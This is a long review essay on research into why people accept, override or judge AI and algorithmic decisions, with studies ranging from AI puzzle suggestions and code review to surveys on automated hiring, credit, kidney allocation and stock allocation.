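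Twelve or thirteen students rejected the suggestion with little or no attempt to explain it (the text and the statistics differ by one). Nearly all had just been told that their previous answer was right, and one called the suggested 40 "an unusable answer". About half of the 50 students tried to understand the suggestion and then rejected it. Four of these had found a pattern behind it but preferred their own solution because it was simpler and matched the earlier puzzles. Five students accepted the suggestion after finding an explanation for it.

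The remaining six accepted the AI's answer without finding a pattern that explained it, and five of these had been told that their previous answer was wrong. One accepted immediately, saying he expected this puzzle to be harder than the one he had failed. The others searched for a pattern, found none and gave the AI's answer anyway. One said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution." In the first experiment, all six cases would have counted as blind acceptance, because none of the participants could write down a reason. The think-aloud recordings show that someone can work hard on a suggestion and still accept it without understanding it.

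Di Prisco and Dello Russo call it "problematization pivoting" when a person stops trying to solve the puzzle and spends the remaining time trying to justify the AI's answer. They identified it in seven of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion. Students who had been told they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds looking for the AI's logic, compared with 41 seconds for the others, but most still rejected the suggestion. In the interviews, students' responses also varied with their confidence in their own skills, their attitude to AI and their fear that it might mislead them.

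Seven students are too few to show how common this is, but a third experiment suggests why it matters. Di Prisco and Dello Russo told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong, then gave one group a suggestion that no pattern could explain. In that group, 65% solved the last puzzle, compared with about 90% of those who received no suggestion.

### Using a confidence display

People can also accept a system's decisions selectively, if they have some way of knowing which ones to check. Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, gave 130 online participants ten rounds of an image-sorting task. In each round, participants had 15 seconds to review 15 pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs, and to approve or override each label. On average, three of the 15 labels were wrong. Participants received $3 plus a bonus that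 started at $10 and fell by 25 cents for every picture left with the wrong label.

A green border marked labels for which the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border marked the rest. Half of the experiment used an uncalibrated model, which showed high confidence whether or not it was right. The other half used a calibrated model, whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Participants then described their interactions with the model, its accuracy and its reliability, and answered "What strategy or strategies did you use to monitor the machine learning algorithm?" None of the questions asked directly why they had approved or overridden a label, so their reasons have to be inferred from these answers.

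Two coders built a codebook without knowing which model each participant had used. They compared their coding of each question and settled differences by discussion, and a third coder broke ties. Four other people then checked the themes. They reached more than 75% agreement on each main sub-theme for at least one question, but agreement on the other questions could have been much lower.

Earlier studies with rating scales had found that people trusted calibrated models more and rated their performance higher. The written answers also describe how people used the colored borders that showed the model's confidence. Users of the calibrated model more often described concentrating on the pictures with yellow borders and leaving the green ones alone. One wrote of "burning through my bonus" before switching to this approach. Users of the uncalibrated model more often described checking every picture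 themselves. One participant ignored the borders because there was enough time to look at everything, a reason that had little to do with trust. If more labels had been wrong, this participant would probably have used the borders to decide where to look.

Some participants judged the model more harshly than its performance seemed to justify. One thought it did a fair job but would use only a nearly perfect model. Such comments were about as common for the better-calibrated model as for the other, so better calibration did not seem to affect that standard. On a rating scale, this view might have appeared only as a low score for reliability.

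The comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than they appear. Meyers and colleagues report that comments about the model being accurate when confident appeared 430% more often among users of the calibrated model, but they don't give the counts. Having 3 comments in one group and 16 in the other would produce roughly that figure. They also treated any difference of more than 30% as notable without a statistical test, and a participant who raised the same theme in several answers could be counted more than once. The descriptions of strategies are good evidence that people used the borders in these ways, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

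### Reasons that leave out the AI

When a language model's recommendation comes with reasons, it is harder to know whether people are reporting their own reasons or the model's. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a Python project, each of which a language model had reviewed. Depending on the condition, participants saw only the model's recommendation to accept or reject, the recommendation with review comments, or both with further explanations attached to particular lines of code. They gave a reason for each decision, and the researchers coded these reasons.

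In every condition, the reasons participants gave most often were the change's effect on readability and whether the code was correct. When participants saw only the recommendation, none gave agreement with the AI as a reason, although they often made the decision it recommended. They may have reached those decisions without being influenced by the AI, but the amount of explanation did affect how often they agreed with it. Agreement was highest, at 89%, when they saw the recommendation with review comments, and lowest when they saw only the recommendation. Trust, however, was highest with the full explanations.

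The programmers' reasons were about the code, so they would not have revealed this effect. For example, if an AI's review comment points out that a change makes a function easier to read, a programmer may look, agree and write "more readable" as her reason. That would be her honest reason, even though the AI drew her attention to it.

People mention the AI much more when a researcher offers it as a possible answer. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could use evidence as well as an AI's advice. When they didn't use the evidence, they reported relying on the AI's explanation in 59% of cases, its verdict in 48%, its certainty in 40% and their own knowledge in 27%. They probably chose these from a list, since they could give several reasons and only 3% of cases came under "other". The tasks differ, so the comparison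 isn't a direct test, but it fits the kitchen players' answers about pay. When people don't mention a reason in free text, that is weak evidence that it played no part.

Reasons for accepting can be vaguer than reasons for rejecting. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether having to write a justification reduces uncritical use of AI writing suggestions. Of 22 explanations for accepting a suggested data source, 10 were general endorsements, while only 3 of 45 explanations for rejecting a suggested theory gave no specific reason. People who reject a suggestion have usually found something wrong with it, but they may accept one simply because they found no fault. Researchers who code only specific reasons will therefore learn more about why people override suggestions than about why they accept them.

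*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* reports an experiment that varied an AI's reasons separately from its recommendations. After completing a questionnaire about their values, 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. They most often wanted to ask the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against (40% of choices). The adviser that appealed to their values and recommended the option those values favoured was chosen 31% of the time. Participants therefore didn't especially look for confirmation when choosing which adviser to ask, though it may be a common reason for accepting advice. The experiment did not measure whether they would have followed the advice.

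### The same advice for everyone

When everyone in a group receives the same advice about the same task, differences in their reasons can't be due to differences in the cases. Random assignment also allows comparisons between groups. Users of the calibrated image model wrote more about the coloured borders, and unless this happened by chance, the most likely explanation is the model they had used. If a bank found a similar difference between two branches, it could be because the branches had different customers.

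Experimenters can also compare an explanation with what the person did. Lee and Sinchaisri print each player's results beside the quotations. One player complained that following the tip took longer, and one of the two rounds in which the server cooked twice took 48 steps, compared with 38 or 39 in every other round. Another wrote that he had the server cook only once because the sous-chef was faster, but the server had cooked twice in the first of his four rounds. He wrote one answer about all four rounds, so there is no way to tell whether he forgot the first or was describing the plan he settled on.

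Brief answers often leave doubt about what participants meant, and researchers can't ask a follow-up question. Meyers and colleagues required at least 30 characters, a minimum that "It was pretty accurate overall" would meet. Some responses were standard definitions unrelated to the question, which they attributed to bots.

The tasks used in experiments also limit which reasons people give. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people who didn't want AI help with allocating tasks mostly wrote that the job was simple enough without it or that they should make the decision themselves. Three language models coded these answers, and the paper presents the results as suggestive. People can reasonably decline help with a short online exercise because it is simple, but that reason would apply less to a doctor treating a complicated patient.

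The kitchen players had no private knowledge of the server, and the image sorters knew nothing about a cat beyond its picture. Both groups therefore had little opportunity to override a recommendation because it lacked context. They also had no manager who might question them later, so they had little reason to fear blame. An image sorter who approved a wrong label could lose at most 25 cents.

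## What decision subjects and the public say

The kitchen players and image sorters were using a system's advice, whereas decision subjects usually can't override a decision. Researchers therefore tend to ask them, or members of the public imagining themselves in that position, whether the decision is fair and why. The explanations show what people object to and what they would happily leave to a machine, but a fairness rating is not the same as acceptance, since people can think a refusal unfair and still not contest it.

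### Answers from a German survey

The German Internet Panel is an online survey of a random sample of people in Germany aged 16 to 75. In July 2021, 4,090 of them read short descriptions of computer programs that used personal data in banking, hiring, criminal justice and unemployment services. In one description, a company's program compared a job applicant's CV and public information from the internet with data on current employees. It then recommended whether to hire the applicant, and a human resources employee decided. In other versions, the program decided alone, used no internet data or made a punitive decision, such as dismissing someone after a probation period.

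Each respondent rated the fairness of four descriptions, one from each area, and explained the first rating. The question was "Why do you find this way of making a decision", followed by the rating they had chosen, from "not at all fair" to "very fair". The survey's designers deliberately did not define fairness.

Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed the 3,697 usable answers, half of which had 12 words or fewer. They used qualitative content analysis, developing the codes as they read and discussing them until they agreed. They set aside 293 answers as too vague or off topic and gave each of the other 3,404 one to five codes.

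| Theme | Codes, with the number of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human elements in decision-making | Human individuality 745; human decider 513; interpersonal contact 388; human prejudice 96; more than one decider 68; autonomy of the affected person 62; lack of trust towards AI 14 | 1,886 |
| Shortcomings of the data | Limited data 600; distorted data 252; outdated data 225; historical bias 11 | 1,088 |
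| Social impact of AI | Violation of privacy 222; purpose of AI 149; unequal access to resources 134; meritocracy 126; risk of being influenced by AI 32; surveillance 25; loss of diversity 16 | 704 |
| Properties of AI | AI as an assisting tool 404; objectivity of AI 169; the person behind AI 50; AI fallibility 40; lack of transparency 25 | 688 |

Braun and Clarke would probably call these themes "topic summaries". The first theme includes both people who want a human to decide and people who fear the human's prejudices, so the codes are more informative than the totals.

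The most common objection, in about 22% of the coded answers, was that every person is different and nobody should be judged by how others behaved. Another objection, in about 18%, was that the data would capture too little of a person's life. One respondent pointed out that three years out of work might mean cancer or parental leave. In about 15%, respondents thought that only a human should make such a decision, in some cases because a human can be held accountable for a mistake. In another 11%, they wanted the person concerned to be able to explain their circumstances in a conversation.

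The descriptions may have prompted some of these answers. Respondents who had just read that a program compares applicants with existing employees were likely to think about whether people are comparable. Respondents also wrote more often about distorted data and privacy when the program used information from the internet, and about limited data when it decided without a human.

Four codes appeared mostly alongside favourable ratings. The most common, in about 12% of answers, was AI as an assisting tool. These respondents valued a program's ability to process a lot of data quickly, as long as a human made the final decision. Another 5% thought a program would be objective because it has no feelings or prejudices. Some respondents accepted automation because they thought it served a legitimate purpose, such as protecting a bank from bad loans, or would reward merit.

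However, the counts for purpose and merit overstate support for automation. Szafran and Bach's purpose category includes a complaint that an employment agency should help people find work rather than punish them, which is a case of goal mismatch. Their merit category includes a respondent who opposed early release from prison no matter who decided it.

A rating of "unfair" could also reflect concern about the human in the description. Respondents who mentioned human prejudice mostly chose that rating, and one worried that the employee with the final say might dislike the applicant. Many supporters of automation, however, found this human control reassuring.

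### Judged by other people's behaviour

Interviews show more fully why comparison with other people bothers decision subjects. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about 15 fictional decisions. The decisions were about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all went against the person affected.

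In one case, an insurer's computer denies its cheapest premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old who occasionally speeds and has had one accident, which wasn't her fault. Participants saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of four kinds:

- **Input influence** lists how strongly each fact counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity** states how much each fact would have to change to alter the result.
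- **Case-based** describes a similar person from the past. Sarah learns about Claire, a driver with much the same record who had an accident the following year.
- **Demographic** gives the results for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

Several participants rejected any use of statistics about other people. The paper's title quotes one of them, who thought the system ignored what the man in the case had achieved. Others doubted only the quality of the statistics, and one wanted to know how many previous customers' data the company had used. A larger sample might satisfy this participant, but not those who rejected such statistics altogether.

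Participants were often more comfortable when the decision depended on the person's own conduct. One agreed with refusing a loan to a man with existing debts because his record showed he couldn't repay. Another approved of a refusal where the applicant was told he would have succeeded with £2,000 more income, because this gave him something to aim for. A third objected to using gender or place of birth, which nobody chooses. Some participants found it undignified for a machine to decide about a person, and others doubted that fairness applied to a computer.

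Binns and colleagues then asked 325 people online to rate similar cases. People who thought the process was fair also tended to think the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.69). The correlation between understanding the process and thinking the outcome was deserved was weaker (0.36), so explaining a refusal clearly may not persuade people that it is right.

The kind of explanation made little difference when each participant saw only one. A separate group of 65 saw all four kinds for the same case and gave case-based explanations lower fairness ratings than sensitivity explanations. This fits the interviews, since the case-based explanation suggests to Sarah that she is paying more because Claire had an accident.

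### Explanations and room to negotiate

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied what people want from an automated decision-maker. The researchers, from Google and the market research company Ipsos, held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants heard a presentation about AI, then discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and identifying suspects. The more accurate systems typically offered less explanation, oversight or chance to appeal.

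Participants wanted explanations mostly for practical reasons. An explanation could reveal discrimination or a mistake in the data, provide grounds for an appeal, or show a rejected applicant what to improve. Some thought people deserved an explanation as a matter of respect. A few worried that doctors would stop learning about strokes if a machine diagnosed strokes without explanation. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same system, someone could send a thousand applications and have them all rejected.

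Even a good explanation doesn't help someone whose data are correct but who doesn't meet the criteria. Participants wanted to be able to ask for an exception, which Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability. An American gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree and leaves the family with huge medical bills. A British participant would have asked an employer for a month's trial in place of a missing qualification.

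Some even valued human inconsistency. One American had phoned a credit card company at 11:00 and again at 1:00 and got different answers. Automation would remove this second chance, but also the advantage it gives people who know how to argue with a call centre.

Participants thought machines were faster and more consistent than humans, could handle more cases and were well suited to straightforward decisions. They disagreed about accuracy but often gave it priority for diagnosing strokes. A Finnish participant said a good explanation was little consolation "if you're already in a casket". But when the task was identifying suspects, an American participant preferred the system that was right only 75% of the time, reasoning that nobody would trust it enough to use its results as evidence.

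The workshops, held in November and December 2019, and the study by Binns and colleagues both predate today's language models. Participants commonly described AI as applying rigid criteria, such as checking whether an applicant had a degree. An applicant could now discuss a gap in employment with a language model, so people might be less certain that a machine can't negotiate. This would not change the minds of those who think a human should be accountable for the decision.

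More recent evidence suggests that explanations matter most when they address the individual case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate the fairness of decisions about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and university admission. Each participant was told that either a human or an automated system had made the decision. Some saw no reasons, only a reference to the "applicable regulations", or a list of the criteria. Others saw the criteria along with how they applied to the person, or what would have changed the result.

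Henning and Langenbach found that people generally rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings of both, but those of automated decisions rose more, and in some cases the gap practically closed. Binns and colleagues had found little effect when people saw only one kind of explanation, perhaps because their study compared detailed explanations with one another and had only 65 people in each group. Henning and Langenbach had more than 400 in each group and included decisions without reasons.

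The researchers wrote the reasons in this experiment rather than taking them from a real system, so the ratings measure how people react to a decision that appears to address someone's circumstances. A university could achieve the same improvement by rewriting its rejection letters, without changing how its system chooses students.

### Accepting automation in one setting but not another

The same person can accept automation for one decision and reject it for another. An American in the workshops thought a driver who ran a red light should get an automatic ticket without explanation, because the facts were beyond dispute. The same participant regretted the lack of a "human element" in credit scoring and described an Old West bank manager who would lend to someone because he knew the family. A German participant saw no need for a human judge to decide a parking fine if the photograph was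 completely reliable. But when a system was wrong 5% of the time, this participant put transparency ahead of accuracy, for fear of being in the 5%.

Both were willing to leave a decision to a machine when the rule was simple and the facts were certain. The consequences mattered too. A British participant at first favoured the most accurate system for credit scoring because the decision seemed clear-cut, but then worried about a mistaken rejection that nobody could explain. Another German was less worried about screening job applicants than about identifying suspects, because a rejected applicant can try other companies.

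In *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024) examined public reactions to seven real events, from an AI's victory at the board game Go to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. They used software to measure the tone of 184,637 Facebook and Reddit posts and did a thematic analysis of 81 news articles, press releases and interviews. The study shows what people objected to in real systems, but it compares reactions to different events without following individuals from one to the next, so it can't show whether the same people changed their minds.

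Many of the objections concerned how an organisation had used the technology. The company Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet for police facial recognition without asking the people in them. In the United Kingdom, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to help set grades in 2020, and students protested that they had no chance to show what they could do. Users of Apple's voice assistant Siri had agreed to let software process their recordings, but were upset to learn that human contractors also listened to them.

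Oomen and colleagues conclude that the public easily forgives an AI's errors but not an organisation's bad choices. Participants in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion were less forgiving of errors, but they had a bonus at stake.

The measurements of tone add little to this. Posts about traffic and surveillance were more negative than posts about entertainment and personal devices, but by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts about Ofqual were among the most positive, largely because people were celebrating the end of its algorithm. Oomen and colleagues also found more negative reactions to government use of AI than to commercial use. But both government cases, Ofqual and Clearview AI, also involved using people's data without consent, and seven cases are too few to tell whether government use or the lack of consent mattered.

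### Impartial or individual treatment

People in these studies disagree most sharply about whether a decision-maker should treat everyone alike. One respondent to the German survey called automation basically fair because "the same regulations would apply to everyone". Another objected that people with similar experiences may not behave similarly. Both wanted to prevent arbitrary decisions, but the first had in mind officials acting on a whim, and the second had in mind people being refused because of how strangers behaved.

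Suppose the shop owner who was ill last year applies to a bank where nobody can change the scoring system's decisions. Loan officers can't hold his accent against him, but they also can't help him if they believe his story. If the bank lets officers make exceptions, he gets a chance to explain, but an applicant who is friends with the manager may also get special treatment.

People who favour automation for its impartiality tend to compare it with a prejudiced human, while those who want individual treatment compare it with a sympathetic one. In the German survey, answers about individuality outnumbered answers about objectivity by more than four to one. But the balance may depend on the question. Szafran and Bach cite a survey by Helberger and colleagues (2020) that asked 958 Dutch adults whether a human or an AI would make fairer decisions, without specifying a use. Overall, respondents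 thought the AI would be fairer.

When a decision is severe, people give reasons both for and against using an algorithm. In the German survey, punitive decisions prompted more calls for a personal conversation than helpful ones did, but also more answers about objectivity, merit and the program's purpose. Szafran and Bach suggest that believing the machine is objective may help people justify harsh decisions. The comparison is imperfect because all the criminal justice descriptions concerned early release, which counted as help, so the punitive decisions came only from other settings.

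In the workshops, views depended more clearly on whether the recorded facts were enough to settle the matter. A photograph of a car in a no-parking zone contains nearly everything the rule requires, so treating every driver alike seems fair. A credit record leaves out why someone missed a payment, so two people with the same record may not be in the same position. Someone can therefore support impartial treatment in one case and individual treatment in another without being inconsistent.

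Szafran and Bach suggest that people who have faced discrimination may see more promise in AI. One German respondent thought full automation could help people who had been unable to find work because of their appearance. But Szafran and Bach did not compare answers by respondents' background, and one study they review suggests the opposite. Bedemariam and Wessel (2023) had 282 North Americans apply for a paid online task and told them that either an employee or an AI had accepted or rejected them. Black respondents said more often than white respondents that humans notice qualities an AI can't detect and that an AI only follows its programming.

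### Imagined decisions

Most of the decisions in these studies were hypothetical. Of the 19 people Binns and colleagues interviewed, six had applied for a loan and one had lost a seat on an overbooked flight. Most of the workshop participants didn't see the decisions they discussed as a common part of their lives.

People who have experienced automated decisions may emphasise different reasons. Szafran and Bach describe a study by van Nuenen and colleagues (2022), who asked 663 people from disadvantaged or marginalised groups about times when a computer system had treated them unfairly. Respondents described being denied jobs and other resources or forced into categories that didn't fit them, and they often complained that the systems were opaque. In the German survey, only 25 of the 3,404 coded answers mentioned a lack of transparency.

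The two studies asked different questions of different groups, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The German respondents had just read a description of what the program did and which data it used. A rejected applicant may know neither, and surveys that provide this information probably underestimate how much people mind not having it.

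## Reasons for moving a decision or changing who gets what

Many people in the workshops and the German survey wanted to explain their circumstances to a person, which would mean moving the decision. Changing who gets what needs a different justification. A loan officer can hand a file to someone else without knowing the right answer, but if she cuts some loans to fund another, she has to justify taking money from particular applicants.

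### Sending applications to an employee or an AI

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States when they would want an employee or an AI to assess someone. They randomly assigned each participant a scenario about mortgages, hiring, health insurance or prison sentences. The 197 people in the mortgage scenario imagined being clients of a bank that charges higher interest to anyone it considers likely to default.

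Participants rated how acceptable it would be for an employee to assess that risk. They then described one situation in which using employees would be beneficial and one in which it would be harmful, and answered the same questions about an AI. Their answers describe the kinds of cases they would send to an employee or an AI, although they didn't assign any applications.

| What the employee or AI assesses | Employee acceptable | AI acceptable |
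|---|---|---|
| A mortgage client's risk of default | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| A job applicant's quality | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| A prisoner's risk of reoffending | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| An insurance applicant's risk of heart disease | 49% | 48% |

Participants significantly preferred the employee to the AI in every scenario except insurance. The AI was about as acceptable in the insurance scenario as in the mortgage scenario, but the employee was much less acceptable. Some participants worried about employees judging heart disease without medical knowledge, which suggests that people want a human decision-maker only if they expect that person to be competent.

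In the mortgage scenario, participants who chose an employee mostly cited missing context. They mentioned clients who were self-employed or had irregular incomes, and clients who had recently divorced, fallen ill, lost a job or immigrated. One pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may not have a long credit history. They expected an employee to ask questions and, if necessary, set the data aside.

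Participants would use an AI to handle large numbers of applications and to check clear requirements, such as whether a job applicant has the right education. They also thought it could spot patterns that people miss. Many of their reasons for using it were complaints about employees, who might be tired, in a bad mood, under pressure to meet a quota or inclined to help their friends. One participant discussing mortgages said that the AI "is not racist", while another expected it to learn discrimination from past lending decisions.

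Bosri and colleagues used the answer "A person has compassion and empathy" to illustrate two codes, one about a benefit of human judgement and the other about the risk that empathy distorts it. They don't report how many people gave each reason, and such counts would be hard to interpret because one answer can illustrate several codes. For example, a single answer about employees drawing on several sources and past experience illustrates four codes.

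The 26-percentage-point gap in the mortgage scenario is an imperfect measure of how much people prefer humans. Participants always rated the employee first. Before rating the AI, they read that an insurance company had built it from data on past applicants from minority groups. This may have made them think of discrimination, and they read nothing comparable about the employee. Participants also had to give a good and a bad use for each, so even those who found the AI completely unacceptable had to suggest a use for it. Their answers are therefore better evidence of which cases people would send to a human or to an AI than of why they gave a particular rating.

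### Building an agent to decide for you

People who hand a decision to a machine may want it to decide as they would. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom who each helped build a language-model agent to represent their preferences about home energy. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality, household and home. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three questions about energy and compared these answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the model revised the description using what the participant had said, and the agent answered the questions again.

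Participants liked the idea of delegating decisions that they had little time for or interest in. One said she couldn't understand energy tariffs and would happily let an AI find the best one. But at the start all of them preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it. They were also wary of an agent supplied by an energy company, because the company might put its own interests first.

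Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell compared the participants' and agents' answers to a new set of questions and found much less agreement than this suggests. Some agents took the same side as their owner on every question, while others almost never did. The agents were more alike than the people were, and they never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The owners worried about needing the car urgently. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, and the agents wrote mainly about benefits to the electricity grid.

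Fell argues that taking part may itself have made participants trust the agent too much, a process he calls an "overtrust engine". Participants saw only a few tests, and most of these ended well because they could keep revising the agent. They had also put work into it and wanted it to succeed. People tend to accept general statements as personal when told that they are, and these participants had watched the personalisation happen.

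Some participants also moved towards the agent's view. One wanted a discounted tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent answered that such households might find it hard to change their routines. The participant agreed that this would make things harder, and said the agent had captured everything they would want. The agent seemed to represent the participant well because the participant had changed their mind.

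The study had no comparison group of people who received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that taking part increased trust. Fell also acknowledges that people's views on unfamiliar subjects change, so some of the mismatches may have come from participants changing their minds. The permission they asked for would be a useful safeguard if they read the recommendations carefully, but people who delegate the choice of energy tariff because they find it tedious may well approve whatever the agent suggests.

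### Changing a mathematically fair split

People using fair-division software enter how much they value each item, and the software searches for a split that meets a mathematical definition of fairness. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites two studies by Min Kyung Lee on how people respond to such splits. Lee and Baykal (2017) compared how fair people found divisions mediated by an algorithm with how fair they found those reached through discussion. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) examined transparency and "outcome control", meaning people's say over the final result.

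An invented example shows why a group might want that control. Ana, Ben and Cara are clearing their parents' house. Each divides 100 points among four items without seeing the others' points.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Piano | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Camera | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Desk | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The software gives Ana the car, Ben the piano, and Cara the camera and desk. By their own scores, Ana gets 50 points, Ben 45 and Cara 50 (30 + 20). Everyone gets more than a third of their points, so the split is proportional. It is also envy-free, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's share. Cara likes the car more than any other single item, but its 40 points are fewer than she gets from the camera and desk together.

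Then the three of them talk. Cara has been driving their father to dialysis in a borrowed car, and its owner now wants it back. Ana offers Cara the car from her own share in exchange for the camera and desk. All three prefer the new split, even though Ana falls from 50 points to 30 and Cara from 50 to 40 by the original scores. By those scores, the new split is also neither proportional nor envy-free, and both sisters would want to swap back.

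Part of the explanation is that the software lacked context. Cara had scored the items by how much she would enjoy owning them, and she could now raise her score for the car and run the software again. Ana's reason is harder to enter because she wants Cara to have the car, and she can use her points only to show what she would like to receive herself. She could get that result by lowering her own score for the car, but the score would then misstate how much she values it.

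Talking has its own risks. Ana might have given up the car because Cara was upset, or because Ben took Cara's side. Her stated reason and the final split could still be the same, so nobody outside the family could tell. Private scores at least give a quiet person the same 100 points as a forceful one.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney when two patients need the same one. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for such choices. They first discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why. Their reasons suggest where they would want to change an automated ranking, although they were not given one.

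| Fact about the patient | Reasons for counting it | Reasons for caution or leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Age and life expectancy | Younger patients may gain more years | Everyone deserves treatment, whatever their age |
| Dependants | More people benefit from the transplant | It is unfair to patients without children |
| Time on the waiting list | Urgency, time spent suffering on dialysis, or taking turns | Some counted it only after about five years |
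| Smoking and drinking | A sign of how the patient will treat the kidney, or of blame for the illness | The behaviour is in the past |
| Serious crimes | Past conduct should count | It isn't medically relevant, and society is already biased |
| Working hours after the transplant | A sign of quality of life | Treatment shouldn't depend on productivity |

Nearly everyone mentioned age without prompting, and nearly everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. Most participants disregarded working hours. People could consider the same fact for different reasons. For example, someone who considers waiting time because a long wait suggests urgency might put a newly listed patient first if that patient had only a year to live, while someone who considers it because they believe in taking turns might not.

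Participants also combined the facts in different ways. In the third pair, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One who found the choice very difficult picked B because of the years gained. Another thought the advantages cancelled out and picked A, who had waited longer. A third chose A because 10 years could allow a child to grow up before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Others gave each patient points for every advantage and compared the totals.

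Many AI models of moral judgement use a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × years gained + w₂ × dependants + w₃ × years waiting + …

Under a weighted sum, the patient with the higher score gets the kidney. Each weight is fixed, so a second dependant adds as much to the score as the first. But one participant considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because they thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Half of the participants used a threshold like this or otherwise transformed a fact before weighing it. Some also gave a fact more weight for some pairs of patients than for others, such as one who relied more on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. A weighted sum could agree with these participants on most pairs and still get others wrong, and changing the weights wouldn't fix those errors.

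The participants' views weren't always settled. Four changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information might change their decision. A committee member might therefore change an AI's ranking because of a value the AI lacked, or because of a thought that had only just occurred to them.

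Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted to use it cautiously and with substantial human oversight. They would let it filter patients by criteria that people had set, or apply a strategy that experts had chosen. Several wanted a human to make the final decision. Some hoped AI would correct their own biases, such as a parent's sympathy for other parents, while others feared it would lack empathy. These numbers describe only the participants, whom the researchers chose for the variety of their views.

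One participant would follow a fairly programmed computer so as to "not have to feel regret or guilt". This person wanted to hand over the decision mainly to avoid the feelings that come with making it. Voting in a committee could also relieve some of that burden, but a loan officer would have this option only if the bank let her share responsibility for her decisions.

### Changing stock allocations at Tapestry

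Product allocators at Tapestry, a New York company that owns several lifestyle brands, decide how many of each item to send to each shop, and when, with the aim of selling as much as possible. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* summarises an experiment there by the management researcher Kate Kellogg and her colleagues. The allocators were more willing to accept recommendations from a machine-learning model that they couldn't interpret than from an algorithm whose workings they could follow.

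The researchers offer two explanations. Allocators who could inspect the algorithm's workings tried to troubleshoot it, which sometimes led them to overrule it. For example, the algorithm might recommend 12 handbags for a shop because the shop sold 12 last month. An allocator who can see that reason may remember that a street festival brought in extra customers, and send four of the handbags to another shop instead. If she saw only the number 12, she would have no specific step to question. The allocators also knew that their peers had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model, and this made them more likely to accept its recommendations.

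The comparison at Tapestry can't separate these two explanations, because the model that was harder to inspect was also the one that colleagues had vouched for. An uninterpretable model from an outside supplier could help separate them. If staff accepted the Tapestry model because they couldn't troubleshoot it, they should accept the supplier's model too, but if they trusted it because of their colleagues, they might reject the supplier's.

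MIT Sloan gives no figures for how often allocators overrode each system, so the difference may have been small. The overrides were also not necessarily mistakes. The allocator who remembered the festival improved the allocation if she was right about it, but made it worse if the shop would have sold 12 handbags anyway. Reasons about an individual case can make an automated decision seem fairer to the person it affects, but they also give a worker something specific to change.

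### Objecting to the decision-maker or to the result

A reason about the decision-maker can apply before anyone knows the result. Bosri and colleagues' participants could say, without seeing any applications, that an employee would understand a divorce or that an AI wouldn't have a bad day. A reason about the outcome concerns what particular people receive, such as the car that Ana gave to Cara. The Tapestry allocators seem to have had both kinds of reason, since they corrected numbers that looked wrong and trusted a model because of who had built it.

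People's views about the decision-maker may not predict which outcomes they will tolerate. In a later part of the survey, Bosri and colleagues told about half of the mortgage participants that the AI gave brunettes lower interest rates than it should have. Correcting this would make the AI charge some low-risk clients too much. Of the 97 people who chose between four versions of the AI, 73 picked one of the two with the most favouritism and the most accurate rates. Participants had just described how an AI could do harm, and some had mentioned discrimination, but when choosing between results, most preferred undeserved discounts for some clients to excessive charges for others.

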